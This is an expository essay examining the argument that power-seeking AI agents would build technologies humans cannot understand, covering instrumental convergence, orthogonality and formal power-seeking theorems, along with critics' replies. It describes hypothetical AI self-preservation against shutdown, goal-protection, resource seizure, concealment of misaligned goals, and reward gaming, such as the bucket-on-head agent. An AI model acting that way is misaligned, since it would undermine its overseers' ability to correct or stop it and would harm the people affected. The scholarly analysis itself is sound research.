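# Power-seeking AI and technologies humans cannot understand

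## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, *power-seeking* is an AI system's tendency to gain and keep the means of affecting the world, such as money, computing capacity, energy or control over people, because they help it achieve its other goals. Some researchers argue that a capable enough system would seek power in pursuit of any, or almost any, goal. They expect it to invent technologies for this purpose, including some that people could not understand.

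For example, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, imagine an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help, because the system could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Now suppose the computers on sale are too slow. If the system were also good at engineering, it would have a reason to design a new kind of processor. The engineers who built it might find that it was faster than every other processor but be unable to work out why. Nobody gave this system the goal of owning computers or inventing hardware, but it has a reason to do both because they would help it prove theorems.

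Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested a grander version. A program sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, finds the available computers inadequate, and takes over the Earth's resources to build better ones. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026 without any such takeover. A large part of the dispute is about how closely real systems resemble Minsky's program, which has a single goal and no constraints.

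### Goals, agents and power

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In the first example, the theorems are the final goal, while money and processors are instrumental goals. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, an article on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all stop for fuel.

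The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses survival as an example. People often value their survival for its own sake. An artificial agent might not value survival in this way and still have a reason to stay in operation, since it can do nothing more for its goal once someone switches it off.

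For this argument, an *agent* has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. This definition comes from Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). A language model that only answers questions hardly qualifies. It comes closer when developers build it into a program that takes an objective from a user, has the model draw up a plan, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Tarsney considers it an open question whether a very capable system must be an agent, but thinks people will probably choose to build agents, which can take over human work. Bales and colleagues report Eric Drexler's view that advanced AI without such goals is both possible and desirable.

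Decision theorists make the definition more precise. An agent's actions have possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ, and a utility function u assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1 according to how much the agent values it. Each plan leads to each outcome oᵢ with some probability pᵢ. The agent picks the plan with the largest expected utility, p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ). The function u fully specifies the agent's final goals, and the model puts no limit on what they are. Tarsney works with this model but is sceptical of the arguments that every highly optimised agent must fit it.

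*Power* means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined it formally in 2021. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises their definition, the power of a state is its average value across a wide range of reward functions, which play the role in machine learning that u plays above. For example, suppose the value of each outcome is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets a value of 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the best of three gets 3/4 on average, so it has more power, whichever outcome it happens to prefer.

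Tarsney quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls power useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". This makes part of the argument easy, perhaps too easy. The definition is broad enough to cover a spare hard drive as well as control of a government, so proving that an agent has reason to want some power doesn't show how much.

A *superintelligence* is an AI system much more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a similar definition in the 1960s, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates it strictly, requiring the machine to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain. The argument doesn't require a system this capable. Bales and colleagues focus on skill at the tasks that bring power, which they prefer to call "supercapability". They add that because software is easy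 to copy, many merely capable systems might also seize a good deal of power if they cooperated.

### Hunger, drives and reasons

Calling an AI system hungry for power or technology is a figure of speech. The technical word is *drive*, which Omohundro (2008) introduced in *The Basic AI Drives* for a tendency that an AI system will show unless something counteracts it. The word does not imply that the system feels anything. Omohundro (2013), in *rational agents have universal drives*, likens these tendencies to human and animal drives only in that the system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

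Bostrom thinks even the word "drive" is misleading, because it suggests an urge that willpower sometimes resists. Most people file their tax returns because not filing brings trouble that gets in the way of much else they want, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to file. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the example of a traveller. Someone who wants to be in a distant city needs no separate component of the mind devoted to buying plane tickets. A program likewise needs no component devoted to acquiring computing capacity, but to arrive at the strategy this way, it does need to understand that it is a program and that it achieves more of its goals when it runs on more resources.

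The same reasoning can apply in ordinary settings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) considers a system that manages a company's supply chain and gathers resources or keeps its options open simply because doing so is effective. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) see no reason to expect artificial agents to have a "lust for power", or to develop a human sense of fairness or compassion by default, because they do not share human evolutionary history.

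According to Bales and colleagues, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks instrumental convergence seems plausible because people tend to picture machines as human. One way to test this objection is to restate the argument without any words for desire. The plane-ticket version passes this test, at least as a claim about which steps would help an agent. It is less clear that every prediction about what an agent would actually do also passes.

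### The orthogonality thesis

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. One such agent is a brilliant planner whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

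The argument needs the thesis to answer an obvious objection, which is that a mind capable enough to reshape the world might also be wise enough to see that it should not do so at other people's expense. If intelligence brought benevolence, people could trust any system able to invent extraordinary technology to use it well.

Bostrom's answer depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal and does not determine which one. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support this, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them. The existence of moral facts that every fully rational being obeys would not refute the thesis either, since a machine might plan extremely well without being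 able to grasp those facts. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This preference may well be irrational, but it need not make the man any worse at planning.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept all this for intelligence in the narrow sense. They object that an AI system would threaten humanity only if it had a richer general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a system, they argue, would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply with historical examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. The reply is good but limited. It shows that general intelligence and dangerous goals can coexist in humans, so those who think machines would be different need to explain why.

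The thesis provides no evidence about the goals that future systems will have. Bostrom says explicitly that it concerns logical possibility. Goertzel observes that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will constrain the goals of real systems, so they need not be typical of goals in general. The thesis therefore removes an objection, but the positive case still has to be made. Tarsney supplies part of that case with a second claim, that giving an agent the intended values is hard, or at least that developers will find it hard to be confident they have succeeded before they deploy it.

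### Six premises

With these terms in place, the argument comes down to six premises.

1. Power helps to achieve most final goals.
2. Capable AI agents will pursue power on a large scale.
3. New technology is among the best means to power.
4. Such agents will be able to invent and build that technology.
5. People will be unable to understand some of it.
6. What people cannot understand they cannot foresee, check or counter.

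The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, comes close to asserting all six. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that power, influence and resources further most AI goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would try to maximise its control over the future. MIRI expects such a system to win a conflict with people for the same reason a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one, and to surpass people in technological development soon after its creation. It also warns that training by human approval breaks down once people are not clever enough to understand the inventions and plans a system proposes.

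Parts of the argument also appear in other work. Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes "technological perfection", the search for more efficient ways to turn resources into what the agent values. He also mentions that a superintelligence might exploit physical phenomena nobody has yet discovered. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that a planner far beyond human ability may consider options that humans never would and may understand physical and social dynamics that humans do not. This lends some support to premise 5, but it is a claim about the planner's thinking, and a device can be much simpler than the reasoning that produced it.

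Carlsmith's own argument also has six premises. They run from the feasibility of powerful AI agents, through the incentives to build them and the difficulty of giving them the right goals, to the disempowerment of humanity and the judgement that this would be a catastrophe. None of them involves technology that humans cannot understand, so someone who rejects premise 5 above can still worry about AI for Carlsmith's reasons.

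The argument depends on all six premises being true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent; at 95 per cent each, it would be about 74 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why a general impression that the argument is plausible counts for little until someone has examined the steps. Critics tend to attack particular steps. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, for example, calls its central thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

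One can consistently hold that power helps with most goals and deny that AI agents will pursue it on a large scale. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Showing that something would be useful to an agent is therefore not enough to show that the agent will pursue it. The prediction that an agent will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is a much stronger claim still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the argument that power and resources would help an AI system almost whatever its goals, but also cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident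 either that power-seeking by AI systems with the wrong goals poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

An agent seeking power might also gain it without new technology. Bales and colleagues mention misinformation campaigns, profits on the stock market and people simply handing over control, as when an army lets an AI system run its drones. And an agent that wants a new technology might not yet be able to build it. MIRI grants that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than the present one would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, because tests take time.

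Someone can likewise accept that AI systems will invent and build remarkable things but deny that humans will be unable to understand them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another article on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, remarks that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the inventions of the following century. Yet engineers now teach students how those inventions work. Failing to predict a technology is different from failing to understand it once it exists, and supporters of the argument often consider only the failure to predict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can tell what strange technologies a superintelligence would invent. That could be true even if every invention came with an explanation that a competent engineer could follow.

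The last premise is also separate. *Understanding* a thing means knowing why it works well enough to predict what it will do in new conditions and to change it. *Verification* means establishing that the thing meets a stated requirement, which people can often do without understanding it. The engineers with the mysterious processor could time it and compare its answers with those of an ordinary machine. People can also predict some outcomes without understanding the system that produces them. Yudkowsky and Soares do this when they compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, whose human opponent cannot predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Premise 6 therefore needs to be narrowed to the particular predictions and checks that people would need in order to defend themselves and could not make.

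## Why power is useful for many different goals

The first premise is that power helps to achieve most final goals. This is hardly controversial for people, since a missionary and a gambler can both use more money. For artificial agents, researchers first worked out what a capable system could use whatever its goal, and later proved theorems about small model worlds.

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper that nearly all sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to improve themselves, act as rational economic agents, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. The paper introduced the word "drive" for these tendencies. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, explains the reasoning with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games.

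A better search algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve its own software. But a careless edit could change its goal, and the robot would then work towards something else. This gives it a reason to study its own workings first and to state its goal explicitly, so that later versions of the program keep the same goal.

The argument for economic rationality is that agents with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Other agents could also make money from such a person. A system able to inspect its own design could find and remove such weaknesses before anyone exploited them, if the repair took few enough resources.

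An agent with a goal has reason to protect that goal from change. If someone made a book-loving agent want to burn books, it would work against its original goal. Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. For example, an agent might deliberately acquire a taste for revenge, even when revenge harms it, and let others see this to deter them from attacking. An agent also has reason to protect its measure of success. Suppose a game-playing robot records its number of wins in a memory register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can edit the register and stop playing, which would achieve nothing if its goal were to win actual games.

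Self-protection is the simplest case, because a chess robot can't win any more games once someone has switched it off. The resources Omohundro names are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Every physical activity, including computation, uses some of these, and an agent with more of them can usually do more of what it is trying to do, or do it better. The robot could run a deeper search on a second computer, and its goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to avoid taking that computer from somebody else.

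Omohundro concludes that the robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines and steal. This conclusion goes further than the reasoning about resources. A second computer would help the robot, but stealing one is its best plan only if it can plan a theft, would probably get away with it and has no easier way to win more games. An ordinary chess program can't plan a theft, since it considers only moves on the board. Omohundro's claim is about much more powerful systems that can predict how their actions will affect the wider world.

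### Bostrom's thesis

In 2012, Bostrom developed the idea into a general thesis, which he named "instrumental convergence". He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Premise 1 includes only the claim that these things are useful, since the inference about what agents will pursue belongs to premise 2.

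Bostrom lists five convergent goals and qualifies each of them:

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Exact copies of the agent could do the work instead |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals) | An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later | Others would make better deals with an agent that visibly adopted a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
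| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent can rely on expert advice, or the improvement costs too much |
| Technological perfection | Better methods get more of what the agent values from the same inputs | Developing the technology and learning to use it cost more than they save |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing capacity are useful in almost any project | Acquisition is expensive, or rivals already hold everything within reach |

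The sea squirt illustrates why cognitive enhancement isn't always useful. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now has little need for.

Even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might be 99.9 per cent sure that it has counted correctly and that every paperclip meets the specification. With more equipment it could check again and become 99.99 per cent sure. Each check is less useful than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will go on checking as long as doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do. Similarly, an agent that cares only about its home planet could use material from other planets to build defences for it, or to build computers that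 work out how best to run it.

These examples depend on resources being very easy to acquire. Bostrom expects advanced technology to make them so, because launching a single self-replicating space probe could in principle start an expansion across much of the observable universe. An agent that lacks such technology, or has equally powerful rivals, may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort. Bostrom says the strategic questions that rivals raise are not yet well understood. By this argument, almost every agent has some reason to want more resources, but how much it would acquire depends on how difficult they are to get.

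### Indifference is no protection

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model for testing whether an AI system would leave alone the parts of the world that its goal doesn't concern. For example, one might hope that a system whose goal concerns only the far side of the Moon would leave the Earth alone.

The model divides the world into n regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and these actions may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. Resources can include energy, matter and technologies, and the model represents a technology as something that makes further actions possible.

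The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. If Uᵢ is the same for every possible state, the agent is *indifferent* to region i. But it can still take resources from there and use them in a region that does matter to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose a cheap lunch in one region would let the agent get more utility from the other regions than it could without that region's resources. Then every optimal plan includes some action that produces resources in that region, because a plan that takes nothing from it does worse than one that uses the cheap lunch.

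The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region. Let Δu be the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst possible states. The agent will take resources from the region if they bring it more than u + Δu elsewhere.

The Bit Universe, a toy world in which each region is a row of symbols, shows how this works. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can then spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to the region next door, which starts as 1010. If it leaves the neighbouring region alone, it has to burn two of its own symbols to change the other two, and it ends with two 1s, so u is 2. The best plan is to burn all four symbols next door, which gives the agent four 1s and leaves the neighbouring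 region as XXXX. Even if the agent cared about that region, it would still burn something there as long as Δu was less than 2.

The neighbours would not necessarily be safe even if the agent cared a great deal about their region. An agent that values 1s there changes some of the symbols to 1s and burns almost everything else, which is bad for any inhabitants who preferred the original pattern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that humans are in the same position as these inhabitants, because human preferences are complicated and an agent's goals are unlikely to match them by chance.

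Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Space may well hold more energy, but an agent that can collect energy both there and on Earth has a reason to do both, unless collecting it on Earth uses more resources than it yields. They find that unlikely, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and living matter stores about 10⁸ joules more. They give a similar answer to people who expect machines to prefer trade. In the model, an agent trades when it would gain more from trade than from force, and it is reasonable to expect this only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

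Much therefore depends on how many resources the agent would use up in taking more from people who would resist, which the model doesn't estimate. The model also assumes that the agent can find the best possible plan, which requires knowing the consequences of everything it might do. It further assumes that the agent exists outside the world and has no hardware that anyone could damage, that the regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and that having more resources never harms the agent. Even under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will take at least one resource-producing action in the region, which could be as minor as collecting a fallen branch.

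Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful because it shows that anyone who claims a powerful agent would leave people alone must argue either that the agent's goal gives enough weight to leaving the human region as it is, or that interfering would use more resources than it gained.

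### Counting goals

The model of regions starts from an agent with a particular goal, but the premise is about *most* goals, so testing it requires a way to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues provided one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

Their setting is a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. It has a set of states and a set of actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A reward function R gives every state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A *policy* is a rule that selects an action in each state, and an *optimal policy* yields the largest possible total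 of discounted reward. V*(s, γ) is that total when the agent starts in state s.

Turner and colleagues turn the definition of power as an average over reward functions into a formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over the researcher's chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and cannot control that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step, since the discounts on all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ).

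Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left button shuts it down for good. The right button takes it to a junction, where it can choose among outcomes A, B and C, all permanent. The reward of each state is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Because every final outcome is permanent, the formula reduces to the averages given earlier for one outcome and for the best of three. Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and the junction has a POWER of 3/4, whatever the discount rate. (The 3/4 follows from the fact that the chance of all three rewards being below some number x is x³.)

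This calculation depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in it rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have the maximum possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider the permutations of each reward function, which rearrange the same rewards among the states. They call an action optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour that action as favour the alternative.

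In the two-button example, suppose the rewards for the four final outcomes are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Assume that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so the rewards at the start and the junction make no difference. In 6 of the 24 assignments, shutdown gets 0.9, so the best policy is to press the left button. In the other 18, A, B or C gets 0.9, so the best policy is to press the right button. Keeping the options open is therefore best in three quarters of the assignments, and the same would be true for any four different rewards. The junction's POWER is also 3/4, but that is a coincidence of this example, since POWER is an average reward rather than a share of goals. If the junction led to a thousand outcomes instead of three, the share would be 1,000 in 1,001.

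The general proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is best under some assignment of rewards, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and outcome A makes outcome A best. Different assignments stay different after the exchange, so at least as many assignments favour the right button as the left. The proof requires a symmetry in the environment, meaning that the options on the right must include a copy of the options on the left. It requires no assumption about instincts or a wish to dominate, so the argument can be stated without any words for desire.

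Agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state that they cannot leave. Turner and colleagues show that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward will not end up in any one particular resting state if it could reach others. For instance, a robot may pass through the exact centre of a room, but it tends not to stay there for the rest of its existence. It cannot pass through shutdown in the same way, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost can kill the player, most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

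An action that leads to more POWER is not always better for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. As a rough comparison, flying to a large hub leaves more destinations open, but it is a detour for everyone whose destination has a direct flight.

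How much we can infer from the count about an actual system depends on how its designers choose its goal. Counting permutations treats them all as equally likely, but designers do not assign rewards at random. If they deliberately give shutdown the highest reward, the agent in the example presses the left button, and the 18 other permutations are irrelevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking, which may be true but does not follow from the theorem.

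Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

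The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Real systems usually have partial information and rarely act optimally, even when they outperform people. Assuming optimal policies also overstates an agent's power. For any person, some policy would lead to buying the winning lottery ticket, but people don't generally have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER based on the best policy an agent knows. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

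A second paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the requirement that the agent act optimally. It studies "retargetable" decision procedures, meaning that changing a setting, such as the utility function, can redirect the procedure from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and each outcome is assigned a different utility from 10, 5 and 0. A procedure that picks the highest utility survives under four of the six possible assignments. More generally, if one can change every setting that leads to death into n settings that lead to survival, with no overlap among the results, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This holds for some procedures that are far from optimal, including one that learns by trial and error which first move gives the most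 reward. It does not hold for a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings.

The conclusion that most goals favour survival applies to agents that choose actions for their later consequences. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If a decision procedure attaches rewards to the first moves themselves, at least four times as many of its settings favour a fatal move as favour climbing down. If it attaches rewards to the places the player could reach later, most settings favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli also treat a training method as a decision procedure, with the reward function as its setting, and speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve.

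Turner also came to doubt that a reward function describes what a trained system is trying to do. During training, a program calculates a reward for the system's behaviour and uses it to adjust the system's parameters, which makes some behaviour more likely in future. But as Turner and Tadepalli note, this does not ensure that the system will aim at reward in situations unlike those it was trained in. For example, if engineers reward a robot for reaching a charging station that always stands beside a window, the robot might learn to go to the charging station or to go to windows. A count of reward functions is therefore not a count of the goals that training is likely to produce. Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about trained systems, but still finds the theorems informative about agents that choose according to outcomes they care about.

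Other work starts from learned goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Critics doubt how much such results predict. Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that it is an open empirical question whether the most capable trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

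## Whether AI systems would actually pursue power

The second premise is that capable AI agents will pursue power on a large scale. Bostrom inferred something like this from the usefulness of power, but the inference is unreliable because people often don't pursue things that would be useful to them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help Gallow achieve many goals, but the attempt to earn it would take too much time and probably fail.

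### Three claims

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents would likely pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

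Goal Realization is roughly premise 1. Inferring Goal Pursuit from it requires a further argument because an agent can have several goals at once, as Thorstad's bank robbery example shows. To predict that an agent will seize power, one has to show that the agent cares too little about whatever it would damage in the process.

Getting from Goal Pursuit to the catastrophic version requires a further argument about how far agents would go in pursuing their goals. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive a salary every month. Far fewer people pursue money in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people would expect to fail, but also because most of them find ruling the world unappealing.

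Gallow's billionaire example also shows that, before seeking power, even an agent with a single goal and no scruples has to consider what else it could do with its time, how likely it is to fail and what would happen if it did. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, inventing advanced technology first would just delay the delivery.

Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence would acquire resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's goals. This answer works for downsides such as boredom or guilt, which depend entirely on the agent. It is less convincing for time, energy and the risk of destruction, because agents with many different goals would care about these and a more capable system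 could often reduce them.

All three claims also assume that AI systems will have goals and pursue them fairly consistently. Thorstad notes that many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that agents maximise expected utility, which may not be accurate. The usual defence is that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, like the traveller who drives in circles between three cities. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) points out that such arguments can change an irrational system only through incentives. An agent that notices the waste has a reason to make its preferences more consistent, and developers have a reason to build systems that waste less. These incentives make goal-directed systems more likely, though they may be weak where inconsistency wastes little.

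### The reply from misalignment

One reply is that an AI system might lack the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks. Carlsmith's argument supports this reply because it implies that developers will struggle to give AI systems such scruples. Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour *misaligned* when it is unintended and arises specifically from problems with the system's objectives. Carlsmith argues that powerful aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use. On this view, people will therefore use some misaligned agents, and an agent with a problematic objective will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power, other things being equal.

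Thorstad replies that almost any agent will be misaligned to some degree. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To be a threat on the scale Carlsmith has in mind, an agent would need a much more serious defect, and Thorstad describes two. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent sees much less harm in disempowering people than it should. In *rapid swamping*, the agent values something else so much that an achievable amount outweighs that harm. For example, an agent that assigns a value of −1,000 to disempowering humanity and 1 to each new theorem it proves would disempower humanity to prove 1,001 more theorems.

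One of the three main reasons to expect serious misalignment is that developers often reward a system for something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more medical trials.

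Another reason is that a goal that works well in training may work badly elsewhere, a problem known as *goal misgeneralization*. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to seek keys for their own sake. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The last reason is that such defects are hard to detect. Advanced systems are difficult to interpret, and one with the goal of disempowering people would have a reason not to reveal it.

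Thorstad accepts that all of this happens to some degree, but doubts that it will happen on the scale Carlsmith's argument requires. The agents in these experiments were very simple, whereas a language model has learned from text about nearly every area of human knowledge and doesn't need to be instructed through a crude formula. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, saying that its goal would be to end suffering without causing unnecessary harm. Thorstad takes this as evidence that a language model can recognise when it shouldn't pursue a stated goal at all costs.

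This is a good answer to Russell's example, in which the machine apparently fails to understand what the person meant. It is weaker against Carlsmith, because under the orthogonality thesis a system could understand human morality perfectly and still not act on it. Asking a model what it would do is also an easy test, since the model loses nothing by giving the answer people want. A better test would be to give the model a task it could do better by breaking a rule, and see whether it breaks the rule.

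There is some disagreement about how aligned an AI system must be to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) criticises one of the main arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and concludes that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but doesn't think a system has to share human values to be safe. Carlsmith also wants developers to control both a system's motivations and the options available to it. An agent that would take over the world if it could is less dangerous when it has no promising way to try.

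### Counting goals and raising children

Thorstad uses a human example to show that counting the goals an agent could have is little help in predicting which ones it is likely to end up with. The power-seeking theorems use this kind of count to deal with uncertainty about what goals an AI system will have.

Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we reassigned the four values among the outcomes in every possible way, a crime would come out best in three quarters of the cases. This doesn't mean that a decent person had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning made the decent values far more likely than the others. Adding more crimes to the list wouldn't change that.

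Thorstad also imagines giving an agent an alternative to shutdown called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this conclusion were right, telling AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. Anyone who objects that an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another must accept that the number of options isn't what matters.

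The second response seems to be the right one, and it weakens the counting argument without refuting it. An agent that stays in operation has options that differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as whether a building stands or a theorem has a proof. But how much extra choice this gives the agent depends on which differences it cares about, and counting its options can't establish that.

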